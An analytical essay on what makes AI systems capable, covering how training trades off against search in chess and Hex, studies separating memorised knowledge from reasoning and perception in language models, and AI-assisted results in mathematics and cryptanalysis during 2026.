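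| 270-million-parameter transformer | 2299 | – | – |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | – | 2711 | – |

Search still adds several hundred rating points. But Leela without search nearly matched AlphaZero with search, so better judgement can make up for most of the search another program does.

The transformer had also benefited from search indirectly. Stockfish spent the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor producing its training data, and the model stored an approximation of the results. The model may also do something like looking ahead internally. Ruoss and colleagues found that a network with 16 layers played better than one with eight layers and the same number of parameters, and they suggest that extra layers could let a network carry out more steps of a calculation.

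Leela's developers have since built transformers designed for playing strength. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes one that plays at grandmaster level using only its policy network.

### Trading training for thinking time

If training stores the results of search, we should be able to measure how much search a given amount of training saves. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this in Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models of different sizes on boards of different sizes, saving copies during training. On the 9×9 board, he then varied how much each copy searched before a move.

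Using ten times as much computation in training could cut the computation needed during play by a factor of about 15, with no loss of strength. If a program needed 450 units of computation per move to play at a certain level, it would need 30 with ten times the training and two with a hundred times. The reduction stops when the search has shrunk to a single position, because the program has to evaluate the board at least once.

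Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on how much the program will play. If the original training used a million units of computation, ten times as much uses an extra nine million and saves 420 per move. The savings make up for the extra training after about 21,400 moves.

Jones had expected that improving play would take much less computation during a game than in training, and was surprised that the two traded off so evenly. His explanation is that computation during a game improves the choice in only one position, whereas training has to improve choices across all the positions that might come up.

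Jones's result means that judgement and speed are not fully separate in such a program. Two programs can be equally strong, one because it judges well and the other because it calculates more, and their game results won't show which is which. A faster computer can also play more training games in the same time, so speed can improve its judgement. This fits the speed account's claim that a slower mind could match a faster one given more time, but only where practice is available, as it is in Hex, which allows unlimited practice games, each with a clear winner.

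The exchange of 10 for 15 was measured only in Hex, and the exact rate may differ in other games, although *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites evidence that strength rises similarly with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago.

Recent chess models show the same kind of substitution less precisely. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that one model, ChessLFM, gained about 310 Elo points by searching but took about 30 times as long per move. Two other models that processed each position only once still finished 50 to 70 points ahead of it in direct games.

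### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A network's judgement is stored as numbers that people can't read directly, but some of it overlaps with what chess players already know. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could identify many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's internal activity, although it had never seen a human game. But Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a 270-million-parameter chess transformer and found that such concepts became harder to identify in its deeper layers, with accuracy falling from as much as 85% to between 50% and 65%.

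In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that human players lacked. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with inferior lines its search had considered. For each comparison, they looked for a concept, which they defined as a simple pattern in the network's activity that was stronger throughout the preferred line.

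Most of these patterns were useless for teaching. To find the useful ones, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each pattern. They kept a pattern only if the weaker version then did better on new positions of the same kind. Selection at this stage removed 97.6% of the patterns. A further test removed 27.1% of the rest because they were not clearly more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

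Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

All four grandmasters improved. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. The largest individual gain was from 0 to 5 out of 12, and the smallest was from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

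The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, whole-number changes that follow this pattern can't produce a standard error below about 0.32. The gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, not the seven that the published figure implies, so chance is harder to rule out.

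Even if the improvement is real, the grandmasters may not have learned those particular concepts. They may have noticed that AlphaZero often plays strange moves and started looking for them. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level already search for unusual ideas. When they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, lessons about one concept helped much more than lessons based on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They made no such comparison with the grandmasters, and they describe their results as a proof of concept.

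One puzzle shows what the grandmasters were trying to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, which provoked the opponent to push a pawn, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around the opponent's king, which later allowed AlphaZero to give up its queen for two less valuable pieces and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would have lost without the pawn move.

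Anyone who plays chess can follow that explanation, so at least some of AlphaZero's judgement about a single position can be put into words. The general concept is harder to state. Schut and colleagues' method produces no written description, and they warn that their own descriptions of the concepts may miss much of their depth. They also admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common.

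The grandmasters therefore learned from AlphaZero much as they had first learned chess, by studying good examples until they noticed more in new positions. They acquired some of its skill at recognition without first stating it as facts, and nobody could yet have entered the concepts into a knowledge base like Cyc's.

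## Experiments that separate knowledge, reasoning and perception in AI models

Language models store far more facts than any person, and some AI commentators think this explains most of what the models can do. They argue that performance depends on both intelligence and knowledge, and that a lot of one can make up for a shortage of the other. They consider a mind more intelligent if it needs fewer examples to master something. People need far fewer examples than language models do, if we count everything a model reads in training. Models still reach human level in many fields because they learn so much, including methods for solving familiar kinds of problem.

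A mind that learns a lot from a few examples recognises more of the structure in them, and recognising structure is perception in the broad sense. The argument implies that language models have more knowledge than people but weaker perception. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes a related argument by the AI researcher François Chollet, who wrote in 2019 that a system with enough training data can become skilled at a test without any general ability to reason.

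If the argument is right, models should do much worse on problems where their stored knowledge doesn't apply, and they should be slow to learn in unfamiliar settings. Both predictions are hard to test fairly. A model that had learned a suitable method for every problem it met would be indistinguishable from one that reasons well. Inefficient learning may also reflect what developers chose to work on. Game-playing networks need far more practice games than people, but their developers had little reason to reduce that number because computers can generate games so easily.

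### The same question in two worlds

As with people, a correct answer alone doesn't show whether a model worked it out or remembered it. One way to find out is to pose the same problem twice, once with real names and once with invented ones. Both versions require the same reasoning, but memorised facts help only with the first, so the difference in score measures how much the model gains from them.

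*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) built two such worlds from 161,000 facts in Wikidata, a public database. Each world has 6,290 interlinked pages, like a small Wikipedia, and the two differ only in names and dates. The renaming is consistent, so if Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. A model can still use its general knowledge of what a university is.

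In one question, a model must name the person after whom Ryan Reynolds's birthplace was named. It has to establish that Reynolds was born in Vancouver, and then that Vancouver was named after George Vancouver. In the invented world, the question is about Derek Veylan, who was born in Metronis, a city named after Altheon Metronis. Both versions take two steps, but a model can answer only the real-world version from memory.

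The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Kimi K2. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by how many words each shared with the correct one. Without access to the pages, the models scored about 20 on questions about the real world and about 0 on questions about the invented one. That gap is unsurprising, since a model could not know who an invented person such as Altheon Metronis was without reading about him.

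When the models were given ten pages that included the two to four they needed, they did as well in the invented world as in the real one, and sometimes better. The researchers suggest that memorised facts can distract a model from the text it is given. Supplying the missing facts removed the gap, as we would expect if stored factual knowledge was its only cause.

The gap came back when the models had to find the right pages with a search tool. With a single search, both versions became easier, but GPT-5-mini's gap was 4.0 points larger than when it answered from memory. When the models could alternate between searching and reasoning, the gap was smaller than from memory, by 5.2 points for GPT-5-mini and 10.3 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The search tool relied on a language model and found fewer of the right pages in the invented world, so knowing about a subject helps a system look up more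 about it.

In a second task, models had to click links to get from one page to another, such as from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton to Ryan Reynolds. They could take up to 30 steps, and the shortest route was typically five. When they could see only the links on each page, GPT-5-mini and the Kimi models succeeded about 30 percentage points more often in the real world, and the other models about 20 points more often. Letting them read the full pages narrowed the gap by 9.3 points for GPT-5-mini and 7.0 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

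The models' written reasoning suggests why. One model that was looking for Brussels noted that Ghent is in Belgium, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. It used this knowledge to choose where to go next, much as a chess master uses experience to choose which moves to examine. A model without that knowledge might still reach Brussels by trying more links, so in this task stored facts partly replace search.

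### Documents about things that don't exist

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) always gave the model the document it needed to answer each question. They took the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They then produced ten fictitious versions of every document, with new names, dates and numbers. Rules kept each version coherent. For example, if the original mentioned 14 casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers still had to add up.

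The nine models included small open ones and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The table shows five of them. Its last column covers only questions that require reasoning and have a different answer in the fictitious version.

| Model | Correct, real documents | Correct, fictitious documents | Drop on reasoning questions with changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 7.8 points |
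| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 8.0 points |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | 6.6 points |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 8.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | 6.6 points |

All nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower on those reasoning questions when the document was fictitious. The largest drop for any model on a single type of question was 15.7 points, on questions that required inference but not arithmetic or working with dates. The researchers suspect that arithmetic scores fell less because models are trained on so much of it.

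These drops are fairly small compared with the accuracy that remained. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered more than nine in ten questions about people and events that don't exist, so memorised facts can't explain most of its success on this test. They did help a little, because its error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%. People might also make more mistakes when reading a text full of unfamiliar names, so a drop of this size wouldn't necessarily distinguish models from people.

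One version of the argument that models substitute knowledge for learning ability is still consistent with this result. Changing names and numbers makes facts about particular people and places useless, but a model can still use its general methods. A model that had learned from millions of examples how to calculate someone's age from two dates could do the same for an invented person. Parallel worlds can therefore show that a model isn't reciting facts, but they can't show how it acquired its ability to reason.

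It is also unclear how familiarity helps. Models may recall the answer instead of reasoning. Tighidet and colleagues tested this by checking how often a wrong answer about a fictitious document was the right answer about the real one. On reasoning questions, only 1.0% to 3.2% of errors fit this pattern, and they concluded that simple recall isn't the main reason models fail.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because recall could raise scores on the real documents without affecting the errors on the fictitious ones. For example, a model might answer a question about the Apollo programme from memory. In the fictitious version the programme has another name, so nothing prompts the model to recall the real answer, and it will make some other mistake.

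When the researchers replaced only some of the names and numbers, accuracy fell until about half had changed, then partly recovered. A half-changed document contradicts what the model has learned, so the model has to answer from the text instead. Longer reasoning didn't remove the effect of familiarity. For GPT-OSS 20B, the gap due to familiarity was 3.1 points with brief reasoning and 4.4 with long reasoning, a difference that could be due to chance.

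### Thinking in order to remember

Models can use reasoning to recall facts, although these experiments treat recall as a step before reasoning or an alternative to it. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied three models that can answer either immediately or after writing out their reasoning: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The models had no access to a search engine, and most of the questions asked for a single fact, such as the year in which someone received an honour, so there was little to work out.

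Reasoning still helped every model. Each one had up to 100 attempts at every question, and a question counted as correct if at least one attempt was right. With reasoning, every model got more questions right, in some cases nearly twice as many. The models therefore held facts that they almost never produced when they answered immediately. Questions that needed several steps didn't benefit more than simple ones, which suggests that reasoning mainly helped the models retrieve stored facts.

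Part of the benefit came from extra computation alone. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token (a word or part of a word) that it reads or writes, so a longer text lets it do more computation before it answers. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on one set of questions rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler, and on an easier set from 45.7% to 55.4%. On the harder set, the benefit grew until the filler was about 2,000 tokens long and then declined.

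The content of the reasoning mattered too. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly named Jitari Malla if it answered immediately. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave it only the facts it had recalled, without the answer. It still named Birendra, but when they replaced the facts with meaningless text of the same length, it named the seventh king. Across many questions, lists of related facts recovered most of the benefit of reasoning.

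Recalling related facts is risky because the model may get them wrong. On the harder questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Some of this difference arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained among answers to the same question.

How much of its stored factual knowledge a model can use on a quiz therefore depends on how many reasoning steps it takes and what those steps contain. Under a time limit, a faster model could complete more steps and so score higher than a slower model whose weights hold the same facts.

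### Are knowledge and reasoning separate abilities?

If knowledge and reasoning were separate, they might leave different traces inside a model. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such traces using 24 tests, some requiring mostly recall and others mostly reasoning. It studied 16 open models with 2 billion to more than 30 billion parameters, several of them from 2024 or earlier.

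In one analysis, a simple classifier was trained to predict the correct option in a multiple-choice question from a model's internal activity before the model began to answer. The analysis covered three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On two tests of scientific and medical facts, the classifier clearly beat the strategy of always guessing the most common option. On a logic test and a mathematics test, it barely beat that strategy for two of the models and beat it only modestly for the third.

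The natural interpretation is that a model has the answer to a factual question almost at once but works out the answer to a reasoning question as it writes. The researchers are more cautious, because the wrong options in factual questions may be easier to tell from the right one. Another apparent difference shrank when they ended every question with the same word, so it depended partly on phrasing. Their results are associations, because they didn't alter the models' internal activity to see what changed.

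Within a family of models, knowledge scores rose more consistently with model size than reasoning scores did. Asking models to reason step by step raised reasoning scores in 14 of the 16 models. It raised knowledge scores in only nine, which could easily be due to chance.

This last result seems to conflict with the finding that reasoning helps models to remember, but the type of question may explain the difference. Many of the knowledge tests were multiple-choice, so a model only had to recognise the right answer, while questions such as those about Nepal's kings required it to produce one. Gekhman and colleagues also used models trained to reason at length, whereas many of the older models had only been told to.

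Models seem to rely heavily on recognising the right option. When Wang and colleagues replaced the correct option with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply, even on factual questions. Adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option made little difference. A model that could rule out every wrong answer would have coped with both changes.

It is therefore reasonable to measure knowledge and reasoning separately, but not to treat them as independent parts of a model. Wang and colleagues place tests on a continuum between the two, because models need both for most tests.

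### Puzzles that models misread

Researchers can also underestimate a model's reasoning if the model misperceives the problem. Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test reasoning about new problems with as little help from knowledge as possible. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the position of a yellow square in a small block shows how far to rotate a green shape.

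Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* that such puzzles favour people because people see the shapes at a glance. People given the same grids as rows of numbers find the puzzles much harder, although the information is the same.

They separated seeing from reasoning in two stages:

1. A model describes each picture in words. It sees one picture at a time, so the description can't give away the rule that connects them.
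2. A model receives the pictures together with the descriptions, finds the rule and answers.

They compared this with the usual method, which gives the model only the pictures. The table shows the share of puzzles solved when the same model handled both stages.

| Puzzles | Model | Pictures only | Pictures and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC (small ARC grids) | GPT-4o | 8% | 20% |
| Bongard-LOGO (find what one group of drawings shares) | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
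| ACRE (work out which objects switch on a light) | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |

Descriptions from a better model helped even more. LLaVA-1.5 solved 82.5% of the ACRE puzzles when given GPT-4o's descriptions, while GPT-4o on its own solved 93%. Without those descriptions, LLaVA-1.5 had trailed GPT-4o by 71 points. The descriptions closed about 60 of them, so most of the gap between the two models on these puzzles came from perception.

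The researchers also read the models' reasoning and traced about 80% of failures to misreading a picture. This figure probably exaggerates the role of perception, because they attributed each failure to the first mistake they found, and a model that misread a picture might have missed the rule anyway. In a sample of 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, the descriptions cut perception errors from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13. Even with descriptions, GPT-4o failed four in five Mini-ARC puzzles.

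This is mostly perception in the broad sense used by Wang and colleagues, which is recognising meaningful objects in a picture, such as seeing that nine green squares form one shape. The squares are large and their colours distinct, so fine discrimination shouldn't matter much. Wang and colleagues also told the model to describe the kinds of thing people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes, which gave it a hint about what matters.

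But perception in the broad sense includes recognising structure, such as noticing that every shape rotates in the same way, as well as finding objects. The experiment counts a failure to recognise structure as a reasoning error. Its results show that these models often failed to find the objects, but can't show that models are good at recognising structure, because they still got many puzzles wrong after finding the objects correctly.

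GPT-4o came out in 2024 and LLaVA-1.5 in 2023, so newer models might see much better. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) adapted 20 visual tests from a set that psychologists use with people, and its results now include GPT-5.5, from April 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 55.9%, the highest of 39 models, while university students scored 78.8%. On text-only tests from the same set, GPT-5.5 scored 82.9%.

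One of the visual tests asks whether two pictures are identical, which is close to perception in the narrow sense. Most models scored between 30% and 60%, and guessing would score about 3%. Huang and colleagues point out that people either do this almost perfectly or can't do it at all, and they take the middling scores as a sign that the models lack genuine reasoning. Imprecise vision seems a better explanation, because the task requires hardly any reasoning.

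By November 2026, such failures had become rare on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on tasks that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. Across all 18, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped far less with these tasks than with text, because it is of little use to a model that keeps misreading the picture.

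### An uneven profile

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure all of these abilities in one model. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapted tests designed for people and scored each of ten abilities out of 10.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
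| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's profile fits the idea that models are strong on knowledge and weaker on perception, at least for pictures. The change from GPT-4 to GPT-5 fits it less well. The total score rose by 30 points, of which general knowledge contributed only one and reasoning about new problems seven. But GPT-4 was already close to the maximum for knowledge, and GPT-5's reasoning may rely on methods it learned in training, which the knowledge score doesn't count.

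The speed score is misleading evidence on whether perception, stored knowledge or speed makes one mind more capable than another. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for reading, writing and simple arithmetic, which they do quickly. Both scored zero on the other seven tests, which include reacting to a stimulus and moving a mouse pointer, because GPT-4 couldn't do these tasks and GPT-5 handled images and sound slowly. GPT-5's score of 3 out of 10 therefore doesn't mean that it completes few computational steps per second.

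Hendrycks and colleagues chose the tests and the equal weights themselves, and they warn that the total could mislead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also raises the question of whether tests made for people measure the same property in machines. Hendrycks and colleagues' website lists profiles only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the profiles are at least a year out of date. The newer visual tests suggest that the weakness in vision has shrunk but not disappeared.

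Both models scored zero for storing new memories, meaning neither could keep what it learned from one conversation to the next. Developers work around this by giving models very long texts to read each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because one ability is used to hide the lack of another. If models substitute knowledge for efficient learning, as has been argued, that is a contortion of the same kind.

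### Learning in unfamiliar games

The argument also implies that models will learn slowly in unfamiliar settings, as the leading models did at the end of 2025. *AI GameStore* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on a varied collection of games made for people. The best model's average score was 8.5% of the typical human score. The models did worst in games that require a player to remember, plan and learn how the game's world works, and they took much longer over each move than people.

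ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's puzzles, tests the same prediction more directly. It puts a player in an unfamiliar environment without instructions, and the player has to discover the goal and how the environment works by experimenting. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, both of which did extremely well on many knowledge tests.

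The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that a next-generation model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with the standard set-up. It scored 99.9%, and needed fewer actions than the median person, when the software preserved its reasoning from one move to the next. Since the model was the same, the improvement comes from letting it keep track of what it had already worked out, and can't come from better vision or more stored facts.

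Someone who thinks models learn inefficiently could reply that Astra needed an enormous amount of training before it played its first game. It may have practised on many similar environments and learned general methods for exploring them. Its success would then be another case of knowledge substituting for learning ability, though that knowledge would include how to learn. People also bring years of experience to a new game, so it isn't obvious that preparation should count against the model but not against them.

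The reply matters more for explaining a model's ability than for predicting what the model can do next. However much training it had, a model facing a new problem needs only the additional evidence that problem requires. On these games, GPT-6 Astra needed less additional evidence than most people. But the games are small and respond immediately to every action, so they don't show how much evidence a model would need in a laboratory, where a single experiment can take months.

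## Cases in which AI systems closed a gap in knowledge

AI systems have also closed gaps in knowledge outside games. They have done so by reading what someone had already written down, proving what follows from known mathematics, or finding patterns in data that people had collected for other reasons.

### A language from one grammar book

Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested whether language models could learn to translate it from a linguist's grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. They scored translations from 0 to 100 by their overlap with a correct translation. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who had learned from the same material scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5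 Pro, which could take in the whole grammar book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the book.

A grammar book explains rules and gives example sentences with translations. One passage in the Kalamang grammar explains how *leng*, "village", becomes *lenget*, "villager", and gives the sentence *ma sontum lengetat merengguen*, "He gathered the village people". *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) separated the explanations from the examples and found that almost all the improvement in translation came from the examples. Results were similar for Nepali and Guarani. Grammatical information was more useful for tasks about the language itself, such as judging whether a sentence is well formed.

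The language model was like a chess beginner with a book of 50,000 patterns. It made little use of the rules it was given, but it did pick up regularities from the examples, which is closer to learned recognition. A conventional translation model trained on the same examples did about as well as the language model with the book, so general knowledge of the world wasn't essential. However, both models had already learned many other languages.

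The model read the book in a single prompt, while a person needs much longer. This speed made the learning convenient but didn't improve the result. The person did at least as well, as expected under the speed account when a slower mind has enough time.

In 2025, Renhao Pei and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Manchu, an endangered language of north-eastern China. A good dictionary and example sentences helped models a lot, but a grammar hardly helped. The researchers also disguised Manchu with a cipher so the models couldn't rely on any Manchu they had already read. These experiments used models well behind today's best, which may make better use of written rules.

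### Solutions that mathematicians had lost

A solution can be published and still be unknown to the people who need it. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left a huge number of unsolved problems, many of which Thomas Bloom has collected on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how a team led by Google DeepMind used the model Gemini to work through 700 conjectures that the site listed as open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more in the literature.

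On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two enthusiasts in their early twenties, announced that GPT-5.2 had solved Erdős Problem 333. Within hours, another user of the Erdős Problems website pointed out that Erdős himself had published a solution in 1977.

Breadth and speed explain well how AI systems found the nine forgotten solutions. A specialist who came across the right paper would probably have recognised the solution in it, but nobody had the time to check hundreds of minor problems against decades of journals.

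### The mathematics of 2026

Most of the year's results were new rather than recovered from lost papers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found by working with the company's internal Claude models. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that governs how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and it was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

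djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had fallen. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. One counterexample is enough to disprove a general statement, and a fast machine can sometimes find one by trying a great many candidates. If most of the AI results had been counterexamples, AI's advantage might be little more than speed.

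OpenAI's October 2026 release contained 722 papers on 372 open problems. By OpenAI's own count, 63% of the problems are fully solved and another 27% are solved in special cases. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classifies 78 of the 372 results (21%) as counterexamples.

Leech and colleagues also estimate, very roughly, that an average result took about three hours of computing, used between 1 million and 20 million tokens, and cost $100 to $1,000. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to get through 1 million tokens and about 1,000 hours for 20 million, or between a week and six months of full-time work. Mathematicians had already spent far longer than that on many of these problems, so the model apparently didn't succeed just by taking more steps than people had.

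Reading speed is a crude measure of thought, however, and the estimate leaves out training, when a model may have stored the results of an enormous amount of problem-solving, as AlphaGo Zero's network stored the results of its searches. The average also doesn't apply to every paper. One of the most important papers proves that the zeros in the Riemann hypothesis can't lie in the outer eighth on either side of the strip where mathematicians had to look for them. OpenAI said this result did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took much more than three hours.

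### Familiar techniques or new ideas

If speed isn't enough, the models may have known more techniques than any one mathematician, or seen connections that people had missed. The best-documented case is the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*, and most mathematicians believed him. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample using algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation".

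The model needed algebraic number theory, which thousands of mathematicians also know, and the problem is easy to state. Few of those mathematicians also work seriously on the geometry of points, so the model's breadth probably made the connection easier to find. It still had to recognise that the tools of number theory applied to the problem.

Once mathematicians knew from the proof where to look, they improved substantially on the result within weeks. Four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another old conjecture by Erdős. This resembles the red-star experiment with radiologists, in which a pointer to the right place reduced the experts' lead. If the model had succeeded by holding facts that people lacked, or by doing calculations beyond their reach, knowing where to look would not have helped them so much. But improving a proof is usually easier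 than finding one, so this is only suggestive evidence.

*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), which collects mathematicians' first responses to OpenAI's October release, includes a similar case. Roman Sauer has a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods. He found the trick, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The technique was already published and Sauer knew it well, but he had not seen that it would solve those problems, and may never have thought about them.

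The proof about the zeros of the zeta function also combines existing methods to some extent. It contains a new sieve, a technique for filtering whole numbers, but its stated contribution is making two known methods of comparison compatible. This may be more significant than it sounds, since many important human proofs could be described the same way.

Other results look less like recombination. One is OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, told her husband that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". She also found the paper so badly written that she needed an AI model to help her read it.

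A solution to Erdős Problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, similarly surprised specialists. Price got it from ChatGPT in spring 2026. He had no advanced training in mathematics, so the idea evidently wasn't his. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes the method as one that no human had thought of. According to Nature, this set it apart from earlier AI solutions, which implies that those had mostly used familiar methods.

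These judgements are provisional. The day after OpenAI's release, Aaronson observed that people had understood hardly any of the proofs. Closer reading may show that an idea that looked alien at first is a known one in another form, or that a proof citing familiar papers uses them in an original way.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder still to interpret. According to *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026), it consists of a four-page note and 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The code establishes that the theorem is true, but we can't tell from its length whether the crucial step came from a single insight or a very long search. The human contribution is uncertain too. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), the number theorist Frank Calegari credits Alpöge with unusual skill at getting new theorems out of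 AI. Calegari can't tell how much of Alpöge's success came from that skill and how much from better models and more computing power, but he assumes that both played a part.

### The attack on HAWK

In cryptography, an AI model found the kind of weakness that experts had recently been looking for. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of checking who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack than those already known, in about 60 hours.

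HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice if they could find it efficiently, but not whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found. Mythos found one, which cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack.

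The model had access to the published research and to mathematical software, and it reviewed the literature at length before attempting an attack. Its human operator had studied theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on how to organise the work. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One copy rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. After exchanging messages, they agreed that the attack was sound.

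Stored knowledge alone can't explain this result, because the reviewers knew the same literature or could have read it, and it indicated what to look for. Recognising the symmetry was the decisive step, but the disagreement between the two copies suggests persistence also mattered. A lone researcher who had dismissed the idea might never have returned to it.

Comparing 60 hours with two years exaggerates the model's speed. Reviewers have other work and other candidates to examine, so they may have spent few hours on this weakness. The model's 60 hours also involved several copies working at once, which is far more than 60 hours of one person's thought. Finding the attack cost about $100,000, at least a hundred times as much as a typical result in OpenAI's October release.

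Speed seems more important in a second attack from the same project. AES is the most widely used cipher of its kind, and researchers often study weakened versions of it. The best previous attack on a version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds required trying 256 possible values at one stage. Mythos devised a "fingerprint" of the data that is the same whichever value is correct, so the attacker no longer has to guess. Computing the fingerprint takes extra work, but together with other improvements, it made the attack 200 to 800 times faster.

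Noticing that something stays the same across 256 cases is a good example of perception in the broad sense. But the model also produced about a billion tokens in about a week while developing the attack, and a person working full-time would need roughly 25 years to read them. A person might have had the same idea sooner than that, but hardly anyone would spend a career on a modest improvement to an impractical attack.

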